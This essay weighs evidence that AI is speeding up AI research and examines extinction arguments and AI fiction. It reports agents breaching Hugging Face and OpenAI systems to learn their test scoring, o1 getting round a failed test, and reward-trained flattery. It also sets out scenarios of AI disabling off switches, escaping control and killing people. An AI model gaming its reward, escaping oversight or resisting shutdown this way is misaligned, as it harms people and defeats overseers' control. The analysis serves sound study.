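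For AI research itself, the ratio of λ to β seems to be close to the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation a year later. Staff and computing power for research have also roughly tripled each year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a ratio of about 1. The figures behind this ratio are shaky, since published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for the whole process of building a model.

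The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. The same article presents the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He expects their persistence to turn up many easy discoveries in AI research too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. One would expect a rush of easy discoveries at the start of an explosion, but also if AI agents could make only the easy discoveries, like a robot that can reach only the lower branches.

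### Chips, experiments and slow components

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with AI capability, which may be too generous. Researchers also have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, so even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

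How much a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. The shortage would matter much less if a better researcher could get the same information from a tenth of the computation. Two economists tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

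AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's cost to a tenth makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to nothing makes training only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most where answers are easy to check. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving the software can at most double its speed.

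Money could loosen some of these limits. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve it further. The world's computing capacity for AI is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But building chip factories, power stations and data centres is slow and depends on people's consent. Local opposition, a small defeater in Chalmers's terms, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

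In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. He reasoned that cheap computation can speed up the whole economy only if it can readily replace other inputs. If it can't, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the other inputs hold growth back. Signs of an approaching singularity would therefore include faster productivity growth and a rising share of national income for the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. A few trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would still be roughly a century away.

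Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT, and national statistics would be slow to show an explosion that started inside a few laboratories. In a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. Nordhaus would expect that result, but it would be equally likely if AI research were speeding up and the rest of the economy had not caught up yet. His tests are therefore better at detecting a singularity that has spread through the economy than one that has just begun.

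### What company heads announced in 2026

On 20 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he was placing the singularity in the future.

Elon Musk went further on 22 July, when he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He did not explain the claim in the post, but METR (2026), a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists him among the people who use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any contribution by AI to better AI. By that standard, the process started years ago. Others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

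On a podcast released three days after Musk's post, Sam Altman said that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for this all his life. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. He had been more careful in his 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

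On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of finance officials in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". According to Asianet Newsable, he was describing a broad feedback loop in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and better infrastructure supports more capable AI. He presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the news agency Report, quotes him as admitting that this "sounds very outlandish". The scenario implies growth of about 9 percent a year, which would be exceptional for a rich country but is still ordinary exponential growth. Nordhaus's tests suit this kind of claim because anyone will be able to check it by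 2030.

In May, Clark had estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028, so in October he presumably did not mean that this had already happened. Altman presumably did not mean that either. When Business Insider asked Stuart Russell about Altman's claim, Russell said he did not believe that AI had reached the threshold. He did not think Altman believed it either, since Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

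Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is usually among the most pessimistic about AI, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not be able to tell when they have crossed the horizon. If that is right, nobody can confirm or refute the announcements while they matter. But Bostrom also said that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they can't keep learning after training, which is a reason to doubt the announcements.

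Only James Barrat agreed with Altman. His evidence was a break-in that month at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which he took to show that AI had "slipped from our control". But a loss of control doesn't show that AI can design better AI, as Good's argument requires. A system can escape its operators without that ability, and a system that has it might build its successors under close supervision.

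### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who pasted short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and then handed whole files to coding agents. The company says that its AI model, Claude, now writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its products, and that one of its models sped up a piece of training code by a factor of about 52 in a test where a skilled human managed a factor of about 4. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Those percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

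These numbers show that AI takes part in much research, but they don't measure speed. If a model leads a quarter of the tasks and people still spend most of their time on the rest, research overall may be only a little faster. The technologist Ramez Naam observes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role shows no work that AI completed autonomously. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in June in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, writing that the company had shown faster coding "entirely under human control".

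OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, and they are mixed. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But in OpenAI's records of real research tasks, its models completed without human intervention only 86 percent of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and Naam finds that July was no better than the average for the year so far. On standard benchmarks, comparable models reach the same success rate on tasks of several hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of research ability.

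Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

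To estimate the actual figure, they note that Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and more recently Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below 15 percent even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

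Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall that large would mean engineers were really about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive with AI. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how much one discounts engineers' reports of their own productivity. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

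Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose through the autumn. In the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same document put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The estimate in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, another model, was 1.7 times.

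The first detailed outside check appeared on 5 November, when METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

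METR's conclusion is the closest any finding has come to outside evidence that the loop has started to matter, but it is less solid than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and that judgement is supported by the fact that the company is moving only perhaps twice as fast.

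METR's result doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's earlier statement about doubling. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The intervals around both numbers are wide enough that AI alone may or may not have doubled the pace.

METR's doubling is also consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, and AI's contribution to research has half the strength needed for runaway growth, each advance leads to another half as large. That leads to one a quarter as large as the first, and so on, for a total of twice the original advance. Progress therefore settles at twice its old pace. At 80 percent of the critical strength, it would settle at five times the old pace, and at full strength it would never settle. Cunningham and colleagues'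 estimate of 9 percent against a threshold of 15 is a little over half strength, which fits METR's doubling surprisingly well. But a loop that is still getting stronger would also pass through a doubling, and a single measurement of the pace isn't enough to tell whether progress has settled or is still accelerating.

Bottlenecks could slow the self-improvement loop. METR saw no evidence of one that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz is less hesitant, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

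Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens by stating that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

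The answer matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. METR's figure covers well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, which are the tasks AI systems learn fastest. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason this might happen. A system can get good at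 solving problems only if it has access to them, and for most of the problems people care about, that means slow and expensive work in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues reply that while improving its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover how to learn from much less experience, and its progress would then quickly broaden.

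## Do extinction scenarios rest on a mistaken picture of intelligence?

An AI system that improves itself quickly is not dangerous for that reason alone. The argument that leads from superintelligence to human extinction needs four more claims:

- Capability: the system is far better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, science and persuasion.
- Goals: it pursues something its makers did not intend.
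- Means: whatever it pursues, it will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off.
- Control: nobody notices the problem in time, or nobody manages to stop the system.

Bostrom calls the claim about means instrumental convergence. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a job, and there is a 5 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. It can finish at most 95 percent of the time if it leaves the off switch alone, but close to 100 percent of the time if it disables the switch. The calculation is the same whether the job is curing a disease or making paperclips, and the system doesn't need to fear death or dislike its operators. The result changes only if the goal includes letting the operators stop the work, so the argument depends heavily on the claim about goals.

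### Two stories of how it could happen

Two texts from 2025 develop this chain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April. It is a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and three co-authors. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, makes a general argument and illustrates it with an invented case.

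| Claim | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A fictional company automates its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person | A fictional company sets a model called Sable to work on unsolved mathematical problems, using 200,000 chips |
| Goals | Training rewards Agent-4 for completing tasks and advancing AI research, and it comes to treat everything else as a constraint to get around | Engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers and don't design its preferences, so it ends up with some that nobody chose |
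| Means | Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. The successor gains influence by being useful to the government and the economy | Sable copies itself outside the company, acquires money, and recruits people to do physical work |
| Control | Staff find signs of misalignment, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese competitor is close behind | Safety research is still at the stage of alchemy, and a failed attempt with a superintelligence leaves nobody to try again |

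In this version of *AI 2027*, the AI lets people enjoy cures and prosperity for a while. In mid-2030 it decides they are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down, the company builds a safer model, and humanity survives. The authors called 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario when they published it, but Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that their median estimates were somewhat later.

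Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more. They give no date, but they think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they insist that their book's title is not hyperbole. They present Sable as one possible path and don't claim to know the real one, just as a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict defeat but not the moves. A single such superintelligence that left people unharmed would refute the book, whereas the scenario's claim that something similar might happen could hold even if every detail were wrong.

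The political scientist Henry Farrell is unconvinced by either ending. In Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, he compares *AI 2027* with a later scenario, *AI 2040*, in which governments delay and tame AI. He finds that AI becomes nearly the same thing in both, a superhuman power resembling a god, and that the scenarios differ mainly in whether it shares human goals. People can therefore debate which ending is more likely without examining whether AI will become that capable.

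### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, has criticised the reasoning behind extinction scenarios for years. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse thinking with wanting. He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, with the goal itself coming from elsewhere. In his view, humans have both intelligence and a drive for dominance because they evolved through competition. Engineers design AI for their own purposes, so he saw no reason for an intelligent machine to have that drive. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

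Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that Pinker had missed the argument. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and builds his case on the implication that a superintelligence would not automatically become kind, just as it would not automatically become a conqueror. The disagreement is over whether engineers can give an AI the goals they intend, and over what a very capable system would do if its goals were slightly different.

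Stuart Russell had given a short version of the reply in 2014, in which the harm comes from indifference. A system that optimises something that depends on only some of the variables in the world will often push the others to extreme values if that helps at all. If a system maximises a farm's harvest and its objective doesn't mention the river, it will drain the river as long as one more litre adds one more grain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell made the same point about shutdown with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot would resist being switched off even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

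Pinker wrote in 2018 that weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly forget to include them. He argued that an AI capable of taking over the world would also understand a request for paperclips. Today's chatbots partly support his view, since they usually understand loosely worded requests. But an AI can understand what its makers wanted without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to people using contraceptives even though they know that sex evolved because it leads to children.

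Pinker also quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building a bridge means. He took this to show that safety is a normal part of engineering. The Roots of Progress, an organisation generally enthusiastic about technology, draws the opposite lesson from bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody designed them to and they have no will of their own. Both points are correct, but civil engineers can build safe bridges because they can calculate the loads, and AI researchers can't yet do anything comparable for a model's goals.

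The economist Ajay Agrawal has objected that AI systems "do not want anything". If he means that they have no feelings or desires, he may well be right, but the argument for extinction doesn't depend on either. Soares and Yudkowsky use "want" to describe behaviour. In this sense a chess program wants to protect its queen, because it reliably finds moves that do so. They cite a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to attack a program that had failed to start. The model found a way around the fault and got the answer anyway. They argue that it did so because training on hard problems rewards persistence in general.

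In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays a more technical version of Agrawal's objection from an engineer who writes under the name Sam. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns a policy for getting more of it. Sam accepts that such a policy is something like a motive, and that the paperclip story describes how it could go wrong. But he argues that the method works only in small, closed worlds such as video games, and that today's language models are mainly a different kind of system. This objection would have been stronger in 2022, because companies have since used reinforcement learning extensively to train language models to solve mathematical problems, write software, and act as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

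Russell's own research shows more exactly when a machine would resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and three colleagues modelled a robot that is unsure what its user wants. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the plan to a user who can tell which case is true and will switch it off in the bad one, the expected value is 6 (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore does best to propose the plan and leave its off switch working. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

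Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine resist shutdown. A machine resists when it is confident about a goal that differs from the user's. Russell wants engineers to build machines that are uncertain about what the user wants, but current training methods don't guarantee that a model will have this uncertainty.

Some philosophers doubt even the general claim about means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers two accounts, one based on raising the goal's probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusion. Roughly, the worry is that an action can help with a goal without being the best thing to do. Gaining control of a power station would make a system slightly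 more likely to finish a translation, but so would starting on the translation. The objection is stronger for modest goals that a system can finish than for open-ended ones, such as Agent-4's goal in *AI 2027* of advancing AI research as far as possible.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In 2018 Pinker also complained that the scenarios assume a system with enough intelligence could solve any problem. After declining Alexander's challenge to a public debate, he repeated this complaint in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) and defended his view that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous". He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that intelligence does not lie on a single scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine.

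Alexander soon replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument depends only on the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research that found a single factor explains about 80 percent of the differences between AI models' scores on tests as varied as grammar and software engineering. Psychologists have found similar general factors in rats, primates and people. Today's models are better at some tasks than others, but he argues that if all their abilities keep improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level.

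He also mentions a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which pretends to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. It argues that size isn't a single quantity, because some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even if size can be measured in more than one way.

The parody is effective against the claim that "more intelligent" has no meaning. The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because companies usually train each new model with more data and more computing power, which would raise many scores together even if the skills were largely unrelated. It is also weak evidence about abilities that no benchmark measures. But extinction scenarios don't require intelligence to be a single scale. A system that was better than people at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy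 could be dangerous even if it was bad at folding laundry.

Alexander's case is stronger when he criticizes Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did this easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed to mistakes in reasoning about time and doubted that AI would improve exponentially. He now admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter. These errors count against relying on his view of intelligence to predict what the next models won't be able to do, though they don't show that he is wrong about extinction.

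Pinker's essay of November 2026 restated his case at much greater length. Four days later, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) answered both Pinker and Alexander with a satire in the novelist's voice. Robbins's Rand asks Alexander "Smarter at what?" and gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, then takes half of it back because he needed fifty pages. She agrees that machines want nothing, but grants for the sake of argument that one could have goals its builders never intended. Pinker wins by two and a half points to one. The satire is a rather slight answer to his essay and doesn't challenge his main claims about intelligence. Its most useful observation is that both men consider AI dangerous and want to regulate it.

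### Knowledge takes time to gather

Pinker argues that a system, no matter how intelligent, can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. For example, it can't work out how a new drug affects the liver just by thinking.

Some of the people Pinker criticises have made claims that his objection would rule out. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. But many theories fit three frames, and only more observation can show which is correct. Pinker's objection also counts heavily against any scenario in which an AI goes from its first experiment to a new technology over a weekend.

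This objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the AI takes several years and people give it laboratories, factories and robots in that time because it is useful to them. Sable also relies on people for physical work. Both scenarios may greatly overestimate how fast such work can go, but slower experiments would only delay the outcome unless people used the extra time to regain control.

Pinker also thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a safeguard. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies. In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps people alive because it depends on them, until its own factories can replace them. Whether the safeguard works therefore depends mostly on what companies and governments will do, which we can't predict from a theory of intelligence.

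In 2018 Pinker found it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He has since conceded, according to IT之家, that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. This concession matters more than the one about language models, because his 2018 argument assumed that engineers would take care. People who expect a race between companies have always doubted that assumption.

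### Long chains and missing evidence

In a message reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains more generally that people who build these scenarios start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's case a daisy chain of thought experiments and says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

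The chain holds only if all four claims are true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 66 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has a 6 percent chance. Alexander has put the risk of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which would correspond to between 67 and 76 percent for each claim. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Pinker, in his November essay as quoted by Robbins, dismisses them as "moods with decimal points."

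Yudkowsky replies that such estimates are examples of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. People who do this tend to leave out other routes to the same result and forget that the steps are related. For example, if a system is far more capable than people and already has unintended goals, the chance that people lose control of it is higher than it would seem if judged alone. This is a good reason to distrust the 6 percent, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which would need every claim to be almost beyond doubt.

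Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no observation seems able to count against the theory. They have a commercial interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, but their complaint is reasonable. If a misbehaving model supports the theory, and a well-behaved one might still misbehave when it gets the chance, then tests of current models can strengthen the case for danger but never weaken it.

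Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis tried to test the chain anyway in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He compared each link in the two texts with the record from 2023 to November 2025 and found that none of the required phenomena had occurred. He found no system that had improved itself in a sustained way without human help, and no sign of strategic awareness. People had devised every major advance in how models work. The models' faults, such as making things up, bias and flattering the user, looked to him like ordinary engineering problems. He added that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen steeply.

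Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. To show diminishing returns, El Louadi notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But by 2025 the best models already answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so they had few points left to gain.

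His argument about flattery also lends some support to the extinction scenarios. He sees flattery as excessive deference, the opposite of the cold pursuit of power they predict. But companies didn't set out to build flatterers. They trained systems by rewarding answers people liked, and the systems came to seek approval at the expense of accuracy, which is a small and mostly harmless example of the claim about goals.

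El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on what the theory predicted. Anyone who expected an explosion by 2000, as Good did, should have changed their mind. But *AI 2027* does not have AI taking over its own development until 2027, so the lack of an explosion up to November 2025 is close to what it predicts. El Louadi accepts that the record doesn't rule out a later acceleration. A year later, METR found that AI had probably helped to double Anthropic's pace, which weakened the part of his case about self-improvement.

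### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR, which investigated, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. An OpenAI agent also breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

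Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thought the agents in the July attack were pursuing a test score. METR's findings fit this reading, because the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them. Barrat thought people had already lost control. Both readings can be true, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was explaining why the agents acted and Barrat was addressing whether anybody could stop them.

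The table lists what each side's views would have led a reader to expect before July. Neither side made these predictions in this form.

| | The extinction argument | Pinker's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Capable agents pursue what training rewards, even when it is clear that nobody wants this | More capable agents understand better what people want, and so make fewer gross errors | Agents attacked an outside company, apparently to learn about their scoring |
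| Means | Agents seek access and cooperation beyond their task | Agents do this only if people tell them to or fail to restrain them | Hundreds of agents cooperated and gained access, but in a test of hacking |
| Control | The developer notices late | Careful testing catches faults before they cause harm | Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did |
| After discovery | Agents resist shutdown once they are capable enough | People stop the agents and fix the fault | OpenAI contained the agents |

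The evidence about goals favours the extinction argument. The agents were capable enough to break into a company, and they could presumably have worked out that OpenAI did not want them to. Their pursuit of a test score is what the claim about goals predicts, a system that pursues the measure of success and ignores its purpose, even though this sounds less sinister than seeking power.

The evidence on means is harder to interpret. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so breaking into the wrong system is less surprising than if they had been booking flights. But nobody had asked them to work together, and the test was supposed to prevent it. They seem to have treated access and cooperation as useful for getting a better score. The behavior METR describes can be explained without assuming that they wanted power for any longer-term purpose.

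Later events count against Barrat's reading. If people had lost control in any lasting sense, the agents should have kept their access after OpenAI discovered them, or at least tried to, but OpenAI contained them. Singal reports that OpenAI later decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, so the company could still stop its own products. But OpenAI depended on the victim, Hugging Face, to notice the attack, and a more capable group of agents might have left fewer traces.

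Sceptics draw a practical conclusion from the same events. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, sees the Medicare breach as evidence that the real danger from AI is mundane, and thinks AI companies make it worse by focusing on a future machine god. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, interviewed about the incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), still rejects the extinction argument. Pinker counts unrestrained agents among the risks he takes seriously, along with cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control.

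Ordinary security measures would probably have prevented much of the damage in July. They would also be among the first defences against a superintelligence, so Korman's remedy doesn't depend on his being right about extinction. The incidents can't show whether such measures would keep working against agents much more capable than the people guarding them. Pinker's view will gain support if better training and supervision make unauthorised break-ins rarer as agents become more capable. But if break-ins become more frequent, or agents start to conceal them, it will be much harder to call the problem mundane.

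## How do dystopian stories shape public discussion of AI?

Most people hear parts of the extinction argument in films, headlines and television interviews, and few come across it as a chain of four claims. Novelists and film-makers supply images of hostile machines. Journalists decide whom to quote and which of those images to borrow, editors name the problem in headlines, and readers form opinions from whatever reaches them. Researchers know a good deal about the content of the stories and the news, but much less about how either affects people's beliefs.

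### Four hopes and four fears

Most stories about intelligent machines use a few plots. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge reviewed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mainly from English-speaking countries, for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each paired with a fear of how it could go wrong.

| Hope | Fear |
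|---|---|
| Immortality: AI cures disease and extends life | Inhumanity: people change so much that they lose what made them human |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI provides company and pleasure | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over their enemies | Uprising: AI turns that power against its owners |

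Cave and Dihal argue that human control determines whether a story about AI expresses a hope or the fear paired with it. A robot army protects its owner as long as it obeys, and becomes a threat when it stops. Most extinction scenarios belong with the uprising stories, although Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't rebel against anybody. People who know the uprising plot from films may not notice that difference.

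Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then presented the eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. In *Scary Robots* (2019) they report that only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. Even dominance, in which AI does what its owners want, caused more concern than excitement, so some of the anxiety was probably about the owners. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some attributed this to the power of companies and governments, and others thought the technology would develop the same way whatever anyone did.

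The survey shows that most of these plots worry people in Britain, but it can't show what causes the worry. Someone may fear losing their job to a machine because they saw a film about it, or because a machine has just replaced a colleague.

Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces the story of the robot uprising back to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which took the word "robot" from a Slavonic word for forced labour. He thinks mainstream science fiction has taught people to see technology as either serving or enslaving us. But he doesn't want to get rid of these stories, arguing that because AI is technical and its future is abstract, people need a vivid story before they will join a debate about it.

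Fiction also influences the people who build AI. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes several generations of engineers who took ideas from novelists such as Isaac Asimov and William Gibson. He also describes university courses that use science fiction to teach computer science. He worries that a popular story can make a concept seem established whether or not it is sound. Goode and Grba both argue from examples, and neither measures how many people a story has influenced.

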